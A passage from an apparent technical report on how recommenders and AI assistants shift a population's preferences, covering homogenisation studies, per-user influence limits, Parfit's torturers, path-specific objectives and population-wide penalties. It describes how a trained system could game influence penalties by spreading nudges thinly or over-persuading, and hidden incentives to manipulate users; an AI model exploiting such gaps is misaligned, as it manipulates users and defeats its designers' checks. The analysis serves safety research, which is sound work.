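Metaphors became clearly more alike when the AI suggested them. When people supplied their own with AI help, the change was about a fifth as large and not statistically significant ($p = 0.52$). This counts against the idea that any use of AI makes people's ideas converge, though a null result doesn't prove that this kind of help has no effect on variety. But when Dong and Yakura analysed the metaphors together with their explanations, the wording was more alike within both groups with AI help than within the group without it.

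When working alone, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but this advantage was no longer detectable when the AI supplied the ideas. A direct test of whether the gap had changed wasn't significant ($p = 0.28$), so the evidence that AI removed the advantage is weak.

To see how varied the models' own ideas were, the researchers also gave three models each participant's background and had them do the same tasks. Every set of simulated answers was less varied than every human set, including the one with AI ideas. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the diversity of people working alone. Raising the randomness of the models' output increased diversity only up to a limit. GPT-4o mini exceeded that limit at the highest setting, but about one word in seven was then gibberish.

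Independent evaluators generally rated individual writers higher when the AI had supplied ideas, so the dilemma from 2024 remained. In both experiments people worked separately and could not copy one another, so the loss of variety came from many people drawing on the same source.

### From assisted text to speech and opinions

A writer can use a model's ideas in a story without any change in what they think or want, and their next story, written without the assistant, might be as original as ever. To find out whether people absorb anything from an assistant, researchers need to observe them when they aren't using it. Unscripted speech is useful for this because speakers can't paste in a model's words, which is why *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) used conversational podcasts about science and technology.

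*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of this kind. Its later version covers about 737,000 hours of podcast conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers estimated how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They based each estimate on a weighted mixture of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

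The best-known of these words is "delve". Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing it was about 44% above the baseline. The share rose 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a sample covering all subjects, but fell slightly in sports podcasts. The trend then reversed, and by the last six months of the data the share was 15% below its baseline in science and technology and 35% below in the general sample. The reversal began around the time OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-4o, available free and people started to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing.

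Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", rose and stayed up. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. Speakers could have picked up any of these words from one another, so the podcast data can't be used to separate ChatGPT's direct influence from imitation among speakers. The data also don't show that speech became less varied overall. People rarely said "delve" before 2022, and wider use of a rare word doesn't by itself narrow anyone's vocabulary.

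Yakura and colleagues tested direct influence in a preregistered experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The chatbot had therefore changed which words they chose, at least for a few minutes.

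There is less evidence about opinions. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side moved towards that side in a later survey. But they list the long-term effects of relying on these models as an open question, because nobody has followed people for long enough. *When ChatGPT is gone*, the small study of students whose ideas were still more alike after 30 days, comes closest, but it measured creative work. The conversation records behind the Lock-in Hypothesis show what people asked about rather than what they believed.

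There is good experimental evidence that AI ideas make people's assisted work more alike, and some evidence that people keep a model's words. None of these studies measures whether a population's preferences have converged, so the 51% in the first example is not an estimate of anything that has happened. A lasting change in opinion also need not reduce variety. If an assistant moved everyone the same distance in the same direction, views would be as spread out as before, but the shift could still change the result of a close vote.

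### What a per-user allowance lets through

One way to limit a system's influence is to give each user an allowance and object only when a shift exceeds it. Kanwal and Tran's limits on preference change work roughly like this. For a single number such as the view $x_i$, the rule would be

$$|x_i' - x_i^{\text{base}}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every user } i$$

where $x_i^{\text{base}}$ is the user's view in the counterfactual baseline and $\varepsilon$ is the allowance.

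Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 standard deviations. The assistant in the first example shifts people by only 0.24 on average, but it would break the rule because it moves people with unusual views much further, such as 0.6 for someone two standard deviations from the average. Another assistant could obey the rule by moving everyone 0.25 towards the average, or all the way to it if they start closer, and variance would still fall by 34%. In the election, a limit of half a percentage point per voter would permit the whole effect.

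A designer can't simply set the allowance to zero, because baselines are estimates and no simulation of a voter is accurate to a third of a percentage point. A strict enough rule would also forbid influence that users want, such as a recommendation that introduces someone to a kind of music they come to love.

A penalty that grows with the size of the shift avoids a sharp cut-off, but its shape matters. Many designers square the shift, as Mariano and Frasca do in their cost for moving opinions away from the uncontrolled equilibrium. Consider two ways for a system to win 3,000 votes:

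- It changes the minds of 3,000 voters completely, moving each one's chance of choosing the trailing side from 0 to 1. The squared penalty is 3,000 × 1² = 3,000.
- It nudges all million voters by 0.003. The squared penalty is 1,000,000 × 0.003² = 9.

The nudges win as many votes on average as the other plan, but incur about a 330th of the penalty. Training a system against such a penalty would therefore favour spreading its influence as thinly as possible, if the system gained anything from the votes. Penalising the absolute size of each shift removes this difference, giving both plans a penalty of 3,000. But the penalty would still be the same whether a million nudges all went in one direction or cancelled out. Distinguishing these cases would require a term that depends on the whole distribution.

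### The harmless torturers

Philosophers have argued for decades about harms made of pieces too small to matter. The standard case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and every torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference a single turn makes, but by the end each is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer exactly as before, but each torturer can say that no victim would have noticed if he had not pressed his button.

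Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that none of the torturers does wrong. One of his two explanations for why they do is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, because a person can mind it very slightly more. Each torturer then adds a tiny amount of suffering to each of a thousand people, and the total is as large as when he tortured one person.

Parfit's other explanation is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He introduces this principle with a case of overdetermination, in which two gunmen shoot the same person at the same moment. In the book he prefers this explanation for the torturers too, because it doesn't require believing in pain that nobody can notice.

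Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that the principle doesn't say who belongs to the set. If turning one switch made no difference to the pain, a torturer can reply that his turn wasn't among the acts that caused it. She argues that appeals to fairness or to taking part in a joint project have the same problem, because they seem to apply only if the individual act could help to bring about the outcome. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, adds that an act might help to bring about an outcome without determining whether it occurs.

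Parfit had changed his mind by 1988. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough. He imagines a torturer's innocent nephew who presses the button on a day when the machines are already half-primed. It makes no difference to the victims whether other torturers or lightning primed the machines, so Parfit thinks it should not affect whether the nephew acts wrongly.

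Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also defends judging acts one at a time, but without relying on pain too small to notice. He points out that in many cases most acts have no effect and a few have a large one. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed.

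Kagan claims that the torture machine must work similarly. If the victim were asked at every setting whether he is in pain, he would say no at zero and yes at a thousand. His answer must change between two adjacent settings, so Kagan concludes that he must be able to feel the difference between them, and that each torturer risks causing a noticeable increase in pain. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that there must be a threshold but denies that the victim must be able to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan assumes for pain, crossing the threshold might do no harm that matters morally.

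The two examples above fall on different sides of Kagan's distinction. In the election, most changed votes make no difference, and a few near the margin decide the result. In Parfit's example, a voter has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election that affects two hundred million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per person. Variety has no such margin, because each person who moves towards the average reduces it slightly. Asking whether so small a reduction harms anyone is much like asking whether pain can worsen unnoticeably.

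But the philosophers mostly ask what each of many agents should do, whereas the company that operates a recommender or an assistant makes all the small changes itself, like one person pressing all thousand buttons. Without its system, the variance of views in the first example would be twice as large, and the election would go the other way. We don't need a theory of group wrongdoing to connect the company to those results. Testing its influence one user at a time treats it as a million separate agents, each responsible for one small change.

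The torturers of the Bad Old Days are closer to this, since each makes a thousand small changes alone. But each torturer's changes add up in one victim, and a limit on each user's total shift over time, such as Kanwal and Tran's, would catch that. It wouldn't catch small changes that add up only across people, as in the election, where no voter has to move far at any time.

The harder version of the problem returns when several companies are involved. Suppose five companies' assistants each raise every voter's chance of choosing the trailing side by 0.06 percentage points, which gives that side 600 more votes per assistant. Together they reverse the result. If any one company withdrew, the other four would still reverse it, so the result is overdetermined and each company could truthfully say it made no difference. By Kagan's reasoning, a company can't rely on that excuse before the election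 unless it knows how close the vote will be and what the others are doing, because its own 600 votes might decide the result.

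## Do path-specific objectives remove the incentive to influence a population?

Allowances and penalties depend on how far people's preferences move, whereas a path-specific objective scores each action as if preferences had developed under a default action. The system should therefore gain nothing by changing preferences, whether through one large shift or many small ones. This kind of objective needs a different test, which is whether the system can still raise its reward by changing what people want. With many users, the answer depends on whose preferences the designer declares delicate and whose recommendations the default action replaces.

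### The incentive rule

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a rule that needs only a graph. Arrows run from causes to effects, and the graph marks the system's action and its reward. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its reward depends on how its action influences that variable, with the action's other effects unchanged. A graph allows such an incentive on a variable $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the action $A$ through $X$ to the reward $R$:

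$$A \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to R$$

The incentive can exist only if such a path exists. The path does not guarantee the incentive, and the graph does not show how strong it would be.

In Everitt and colleagues' example, the posts a system shows change a user's opinions, which change the user's clicks. They remove the incentive to change opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but only as a side effect, which doesn't count as an incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally only if a path runs from its action through that outcome to its reward. Without that path, the system can't change opinions intentionally, but it may still change them.

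Farquhar and colleagues show the difference with a toy agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the designer declares the person's position delicate and scores actions as if the person were still on the path, pushing doesn't raise the agent's score, so it takes the long route. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. They consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to the actual state of the world. A recommender of this kind would likewise cater to whatever tastes a population has acquired, including those the recommender caused by accident.

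### A graph with two users

Statisticians already draw graphs of interference, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) uses them to distinguish spillover from contagion. This report's own analysis, below, adds rewards to such a graph and applies the incentive rule.

The system recommends a track to the listener; call this action $A$. Her preferences are $P_1$ and a friend's are $P_2$. Their clicks earn the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the platform trains the system on the total. The shared state $C$ contains posts, play counts, the pool of available content and the recommender's weights. The arrows are:

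- $A \to R_1$: she clicks because she already likes that sort of music.
- $A \to P_1 \to R_1$: the track changes her taste, and so her later clicks.
- $A \to C$: her click raises the play count and trains the model, even if her taste stays the same.
- $P_1 \to C$: once she likes the band, she posts about it.
- $C \to P_2 \to R_2$: her friend sees the post or the play count, comes to like the band and clicks too.
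- $C \to R_1$ and $C \to R_2$: people can click only on what is available.

Suppose the designer declares only the listener's preferences delicate. The objective then holds $P_1$ to its natural course, which closes every path through it, including the one from her new taste to her posts and on to her friend. But the path

$$A \to C \to P_2 \to R_2$$

doesn't pass through $P_1$, so it stays open. Imagine two tracks that she is equally likely to click, each worth 0.5 expected clicks from her. If recommending one of them also adds 0.002 later clicks from each of 400 people who see what she plays, its score rises by 0.8 to 1.3. The system then has a reason to choose it for its effect on those 400 people's tastes, although it has no incentive to change hers.

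The designer could score each recommendation only by the clicks of the user who receives it. That removes $R_2$ from the score, but a longer path remains. The friend's new taste may lead him to post covers of the band, which the listener then clicks. The incentive from this path is probably much weaker, though the graph can't show that.

Now suppose both users' preferences are delicate, but the default action replaces only the listener's recommendation. No path from $A$ through anyone's preferences counts, so the incentive is gone. But the calculation still uses the friend's actual recommendations, so the listener's "natural" preferences are those of someone who lives among people the system has already changed. In the earlier linear model, where the system raises everyone's taste for metal by 10 points, her natural taste would settle at about 8 instead of 0. The system would have no incentive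 to push her towards metal, but it would score metal tracks as if she would have liked them nearly as much anyway.

The incentive can also return during training, because a platform usually serves everyone with one policy. The listener's natural preferences then depend on what that policy shows her friend, and his depend on what it shows her. Training that adjusts the whole policy to raise the sum of their scores can raise her score by influencing him. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that an analyst can treat a whole policy as a single decision, in which case a path through the friend's recommendations is still open. Farquhar and colleagues require the baseline not to depend on the current policy so that standard convergence guarantees apply, and this requirement would also close the path.

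A default action that replaces everyone's recommendations meets the requirement, as long as the default is fixed in advance. The designer simulates the whole population under it and uses the resulting preferences for every score. This closes the paths through preferences, and the listener's baseline no longer includes what the system is currently showing her friends. This kind of default is the right choice for a system that serves a connected population, but it needs a model of how users influence one another. Bhadra and Schweinberger point out that data from a single point in time can't identify contagion as a causal process. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step either, so the designer has to rely on a simulation and its assumptions.

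Even then, the objective still includes the path $A \to C \to R$. The system can gain by encouraging creators to make posts that more people would click on if they had their natural preferences. Those posts may then change everyone's preferences as a side effect. The designer could declare the content pool delicate as well, but then the system would have no incentive to encourage creators to make better work.

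### When the prediction finds a substitute

A path-specific objective may not remove the incentive if the trained model attributes the excluded path's effect to another path. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, imagine a mobile game in which an AI matches new players with opponents. A new player loses to someone with an expensive mace, overrates the mace and buys one. To prevent this, the designer has the AI predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. But the match also taught the player how to use a mace. This skill and the higher opinion always appear together in the AI's data, so the AI may attribute the purchase to the skill. It would then predict the same purchase with the player's opinion held fixed, and keep choosing the opponent with the mace.

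Play counts could have the same role in a population. Suppose the designer fixes everyone's tastes at their natural values but leaves the counts as they are. In past data, a band's play count and people's liking for it rose together. A model that attributes clicks to the count will predict more clicks whenever the system makes a band popular, even with tastes held fixed. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the clicks come from the count or from people's tastes, because high counts hardly ever occur with unchanged tastes.

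This extension to play counts is an inference from Armstrong and Gorman's argument. The failure it describes is possible but not inevitable, because a model with enough varied data could separate the two causes. An experiment like Music Lab, which showed people false download counts, would supply some of that variation.

### A baseline that starts today

The choice of whose recommendations to replace leaves open when the replacement begins. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline draws the preferences $n$ steps ahead from

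$$\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the trustworthy alternative policy, $z_t$ is the delicate state now, and $s_t$ is the rest of the world now. At the next decision, the calculation starts again from whatever the state has become. Suppose the system raises the average taste for metal by one point a month as a side effect of accurate recommendations. A baseline that began at 0 in January begins at 11 in December. This happens even if the default replaces everyone's recommendations.

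Research on side effects has faced a similar choice. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) compares a baseline that starts from the initial state with a "stepwise" one that starts from the previous state. A penalty based on the initial state can make an agent *offset* its work, collecting its reward and then undoing what it did. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues, however, that some offsetting is useful because it can prevent delayed side effects.

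A path-specific objective doesn't penalize departures from the baseline, so a baseline that started on the system's first day wouldn't by itself encourage offsetting. But the system would score recommendations by tastes that people no longer have. Someone who has loved metal for three years might get recommendations suited to the person she would have been without the system. A baseline that starts from the present serves her better today, but it treats all of the system's past effects on the population as natural.

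Everitt and colleagues' model of original preferences has a related problem. They warn that it must predict what the original user would click, excluding changes caused by earlier posts. One way to train it, they suggest, is to estimate how many clicks each post would receive if offered individually. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objects that learning from one post per user leaves little usable data, while pooling clicks from many users makes original and influenced opinions hard to separate. Even one post per user isn't enough if users influence one another, because a newcomer who has never seen the feed may have friends who have seen thousands of its posts.

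### What the simulation tested

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The simulation comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Twenty recommenders learn in parallel, each with its own copy of the user population. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. This method is called *population-based training*. A recommender that happens to make its users more predictable scores well and gets copied, even though no individual recommender plans ahead.

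The path-specific objective uses natural preferences instead of current ones to calculate the score that decides which recommenders get copied. Farquhar and colleagues tested all three of their baselines: fixed initial preferences, a simple rule for how preferences drift, and a simulation of random recommendations. Across 100 random seeds, each reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training, without meaningfully harming accuracy. The random-policy baseline did slightly better than the other two, and none added more than 15% to training time.

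Some drift remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Preferences move faster when users see the same topic repeatedly, which happens whenever a recommender predicts their interests well. Farquhar and colleagues present this as evidence that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee safety.

The simulation doesn't test influence between users. In Krueger and colleagues' equations, showing an article to one type of user changes only that type's interests. The simulation has no friendships, norms or shared posts through which one type could change another's interests. The types do share a recommender, and when one type becomes more loyal, it makes up a larger share of visits and the others make up a smaller one.

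That competition can change the population without changing anyone's preferences. If two equally large groups rate metal at 2 and 8, the average among visitors is 5. If the second group grows to 90% of visits, the average rises to 7.4. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a single type typically dominated within a few hundred steps. Farquhar and colleagues left loyalty out of the delicate state because they consider it fair to win loyalty with good service. Their objective didn't noticeably slow the drift in loyalty. A designer worried about the mix of views on a platform might include loyalty in the delicate state.

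### Stability in a connected population

Because side effects remain, a path-specific objective's safety depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, which means that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs might qualify, because most people can think critically and independently and influences pull them in many directions.

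However, one system may not influence its users in many different directions. If a million users are each nudged about one point in an independent random direction, the nudges mostly cancel and the average moves by only about a thousandth of a point. If accurate recommendations happen to nudge everyone the same way, the average moves by about a full point.

Mutual influence can also make a population look more stable than it is. In the linear model, a designer who tested side effects on one user at a time would find only a fifth of the shift those effects cause when they reach everyone. This underestimate weakens the evidence that the population is stable, but it doesn't make the population less stable.

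Mutual influence makes a population less stable near a tipping point. In the earlier example, each of 100 users answers work messages at night once at least 30 others do. Suppose 29 already do so for their own reasons, and the system has a 1% chance of accidentally persuading each of the other 71. It then has about a 51% chance of persuading at least one, which is enough to bring in everybody. If only 10 people had already adopted the practice, starting the cascade would take 20 accidents, and the expected number is 0.9. The system and its direct side effects on each user are the same in both cases, but only the second population is stable.

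These numbers are illustrative. A population well below its threshold may be very stable, since isolated converts tend to return to the old norm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is a matter of degree that has to be measured, and that nobody knows how to prove it in general. For a connected population, a designer would have to retest stability as norms change, using side effects that reach many people at once.

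### Moving learners between populations

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive instead of changing the objective. Their method, *context swapping*, trains several learners in parallel and moves each to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes its users more predictable soon leaves them, so the next learner gets the benefit.

The first test of context swapping used an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. The agent loses half a point now if it cooperates, but gains one point in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate, but population-based training often produced agents that did. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation remained as high as 20% in some runs with only ten learners.

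Swapping learners between populations didn't work in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the user populations start out identical and then diverge, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping slowed the drift at first by slowing learning, but later caused more drift by improving accuracy. They also note that swapping weakens the incentive to influence a population but doesn't remove it, because each learner eventually returns to populations it has already influenced.

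Krueger and colleagues also assume that the copies of the environment don't influence each other, but groups of real users might. Suppose a recommender makes one group keen on a band and then moves to a second group, whose members have friends in the first. If the enthusiasm spreads to the second group, the recommender still gets part of the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would increase the learner's total reward if more than half of the one-point benefit eventually reached the learner, for example as a fifth of a point in each of three later rounds.

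Whether training would reward a learner for influencing the population depends on how it compares learners. Population-based training ranks them against one another, so the influence would give a learner no advantage if the benefit spread evenly to every group, but it would help if the benefit reached that learner's next group before the others. A method that rewards each learner for its own total return would encourage the influence in either case.

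Context swapping on a real platform would therefore require influence to spread between groups slowly compared with the rotation, and a route that keeps each recommender ahead of its own effects. The groups would also have to be similar enough for one recommender to suit them all. These requirements conflict, because people with similar tastes are often connected. Brennan and colleagues found signs of interference between countries, which suggests that even separate countries may not be isolated enough.

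## How could a penalty count the whole population's shift?

Removing the incentive to change people's preferences doesn't prevent side effects, so discouraging those too requires a penalty. Carroll and colleagues' penalty compares each user with that user's own baseline. The literature on AI influence has no settled way to extend it to a population, so this report adapts the four penalties below from ideas in economics, game theory and statistics.

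We can test such penalties on the two earlier models. In the linear model, the system raises each of a million users' taste for metal by 10 points, 2 directly and 8 through other people. In the threshold model, it persuades 50 of 100 users to answer work messages at night, and the rest follow because at least 30 others do.

### Withdrawing the system from everyone

The simplest change is to the baseline. A *joint baseline* is the course all users' preferences would have taken if the system had served nobody, and the penalty is the average distance from it:

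$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left| Y_i(1;\mathbf{1}) - Y_i(0;\mathbf{0}) \right|$$

This gives 10 in the linear model. In the threshold model, if adopting the practice counts as 1, it gives 1 per user, or 100 adopters in total. The designer could keep Carroll and colleagues' formula unchanged by simulating random recommendations for the whole population together.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure with the same structure. A firm's *performative power* is how much it can change the people who use its platform:

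$$P = \sup_{a}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{a}\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is user $i$'s current data, such as the hours they spend on a genre. If the firm took action $a$, those data would be $z_i^a$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. The supremum, $\sup$, is the largest average effect among the actions open to the firm.

Performative power includes interference between users because each person's outcome depends on the firm's action, such as a new ranking rule for every user. User $i$'s outcome under action $a$, written $z_i^a$, already includes whatever $i$ picks up from friends who see the new ranking. An outcome that depended only on $i$'s own treatment would omit that influence. Letting it depend on everyone's individual treatments would require $2^n$ outcomes per person, while performative power requires only one for each action the firm might take.

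Hardt and colleagues assume no interference only when they estimate $P$ from effects on single viewers. They use a study of search advertising in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a rise of about 21%. They treat this as a lower bound on the search engine's power. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain that the firm would act on all users at once, so an effect measured on one user might not carry over if users influenced one another. They expect the assumption to hold for search advertising over short periods, because people generally don't see each other's clicks. The assumption is much less plausible for taste in music.

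Performative power measures what a firm could do, and Hardt and colleagues say that inferring harm from it requires further argument. A training penalty should instead depend on what the system actually does. Replacing the supremum over possible actions with a single comparison, between serving everyone and serving nobody, gives the joint baseline again. The comparison has to start before launch, because switching the system off after a norm is established may change nothing.

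A joint baseline requires a model of how users influence one another, because nobody observes the world without the system. Even the control group in a trial doesn't show that world if the recommender pools data across users, as with Luo and colleagues' sleep reminders.

Chance is another difficulty. Like the eight Music Lab worlds, two simulated populations would differ even if the system had no effect, so a penalty on the distance between two single runs would penalize the system for random differences. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* explains that in any environment where ordinary actions have large, unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty stops the system from acting at all, while a weak one may let harmful effects through. One remedy would be to simulate the baseline many times and penalize only distance beyond the usual gap between two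 baseline runs.

Even a perfect joint baseline gives one number for everything the system does, without showing which recommendations to change. In the linear model, withdrawing the system from one user lowers the total penalty by a millionth, which random variation would easily hide. In the threshold model, the system could stop persuading any 20 of its 50 users without lowering the penalty, so a training method that tries small changes would not reduce it.

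### Charging for effects on others

A designer could instead charge each action for its effects on everyone, much as a pollution tax charges a factory for harm to its neighbours. The charge for serving user $i$ would be

$$c_i = \sum_j \left[ Y_j(\text{all served}) - Y_j(\text{all but } i \text{ served}) \right]$$

This sum includes $i$'s own change and everyone else's. In the linear model it is 2.000008 + 7.999992 = 10, so the penalties add up to the system's whole effect. Each penalty is tied to one user's recommendations. The designer still needs a model of social influence to estimate the tiny effect on each of the other users.

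In the threshold model, every charge is zero because the practice would survive the loss of any one user. The charges can also be far too high. Suppose the system persuades exactly 30 people. Withdrawing it from any one of them leaves 29, too few to bring in the others, so adoption falls from 100 to 29. The charge for each of the 30 users is then 71, and the charges total 2,130 for a system that produced 100 adopters.

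If the system persuades one more person, all the charges drop to zero. A system trained against this penalty could therefore avoid it by persuading more people than the norm needs.

### Dividing the total among users

The charge fails because it considers only the loss of one user while everyone else is still served. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, considers every order in which users could lose the system. Write $v(S)$ for the total effect if the system serves only the users in the set $S$. For an order of withdrawal $\pi$, let $S_i^\pi$ be the users who still have the system after $i$ loses it. User $i$'s share is

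$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_\pi \left[ v(S_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^\pi) \right]$$

In the threshold model, each $v(S)$ describes a population that started with no adopters. As before, the first 20 persuaded users to lose the system make no difference, the 21st reduces adoption by 71, and each of the remaining 29 reduces it by 1. Every persuaded user is equally likely to hold any position, so each gets a share of (71 + 29)/50 = 2. The 50 users whom the system doesn't persuade each get zero, so the shares add up to 100. In the linear model, the order makes no difference, so each user's share is 10.

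Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list the four properties that together single out this rule:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Users who always make the same difference get equal shares.
- A user who never makes any difference gets nothing.
- If two effects are added together, so are each user's shares of them.

They also describe an equivalent calculation, in which user $i$'s share is the expected difference that serving $i$ makes when each of the other users is served with probability $q$, averaged over every $q$ from 0 to 1. This is the same integration over coverage that earlier split the 100 adoptions into 30 from the direct effect and 70 from the indirect. Each persuaded user's share of 2 therefore consists of 0.6 for their own adoption and 1.4 for other people's.

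The table shows how the penalties change with the number of people the system persuades.

| Users persuaded | Total adopters (joint baseline) | Charge per persuaded user | Sum of charges | Shapley share per persuaded user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| 30 | 100 | 71 | 2,130 | 3.33 |
| 31 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.23 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shares add up to the total, so penalising their sum is the same as using the joint baseline. The system would still gain nothing by persuading 49 people instead of 50. The shares help only if training penalises each user's recommendations by that user's own share. If the system then leaves one person unpersuaded, its recommendations to that person avoid a penalty of 2, although the other 49 shares rise slightly to keep the total the same.

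Exact shares take a lot of computation because the designer has to know the total for every possible set of users. For 100 users, that means more than $10^{30}$ simulations. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is #P-hard in general, which means no efficient method is known. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at tens of players.

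Sampling makes the problem easier. The designer draws a random order, withdraws the system from users in that order, records each change, and averages the results over many orders. In the threshold model, 10,000 orders would estimate each share of 2 with a typical error of about 0.1, using around a million simulations. A guarantee for any game costs more. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) shows that it is enough to use

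$$T \ge \frac{2r^2 N}{\epsilon^2} \log \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

orders, where $N$ is the number of players, $r$ is the range of possible totals, $\epsilon$ is the allowed error across all shares together, and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. For the 100 users, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 17 million orders.

On a platform with a million users, calculating each user's contribution for a single order of adding users would take a million simulations of the whole population. Treating 20 communities as the players would reduce the exact Shapley calculation to about a million simulations, but a community's share wouldn't show which members' recommendations to change. Shapley shares also need an accurate model of the population at every level of coverage, whereas a joint baseline needs one only for the cases where everyone is served and where nobody is.

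### Comparing distributions

The designer could also compare the population's distribution of preferences with the distribution it would have had without the system, ignoring which people changed. This still requires a joint baseline, but the designer no longer has to predict each person's preferences.

The simplest version penalises a change in the average. It gives the right answer in both earlier models, but it misses polarisation. If everyone starts at 5 on a ten-point scale and the system moves half of them up by 2 and half down by 2, the average is still 5, so the penalty is zero. Penalising a change in variance would catch this split, since variance rises from 0 to 4, but it would miss the system's effect in those two models. Variance stays the same when everyone's taste rises by 10, and it is zero both when nobody answers messages at night and when everyone does.

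The *Wasserstein distance* compares whole distributions. It is the smallest average distance that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1(F_1, F_0) = \min_\gamma \int |x - y| \, d\gamma(x, y)$$

$F_1$ is the distribution with the system, $F_0$ is the distribution without it, and $\gamma$ is a plan for how many people to move from each position $x$ to each position $y$. The distance is 2 for the split population, 10 in the linear model and 1 in the threshold model.

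It also distinguishes two cases that looked identical when measured person by person. Moving people towards the average view by a mean of 0.24 standard deviations gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.24. Moving each person by 0.24 in a random direction gives only about 0.02, because most of the moves cancel out. But 0.24 seems small for a change that halves the population's variance, so a designer who cares about variety would have to penalise its loss directly.

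A distribution can stay the same while the people in it change places. If a metal fan and a folk fan swap tastes, every distribution penalty is zero. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, show how a recommender could do this to a whole population. In their model, a user's opinion changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_k + (1 - \alpha - \beta) u_k$$

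where $x_0$ is the user's original opinion, $x_k$ the current one and $u_k$ the recommendation. Suppose the system gives each user one random recommendation and repeats it forever. The recommendations come from the same normal distribution as the original opinions, with standard deviation $\sigma$.

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, users stop being drawn back to their original opinions and end up agreeing with whatever they were shown. The final distribution of opinions is the same as the original one, so a survey before and after would find no change. Yet the expected squared shift per user is $2\sigma^2$, and people move by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. If users instead settle halfway between their original opinion and the recommendation, the typical (root-mean-square) individual shift is 0.71 standard deviations. The Wasserstein distance between the original and final distributions,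 which also uses squared moves, is only 0.29 standard deviations.

Lanzetti and colleagues simulated a recommender that sometimes tried new content. When users had little attachment to their original opinions, the settings that changed individual opinions the most changed the overall distribution of opinions the least. This pattern faded as that attachment grew. Their model leaves out influence between users, and they argue that any such interaction happens through the recommender instead. The evidence on imitation and norms contradicts that claim, but people can trade positions in the distribution whether or not they influence one another.

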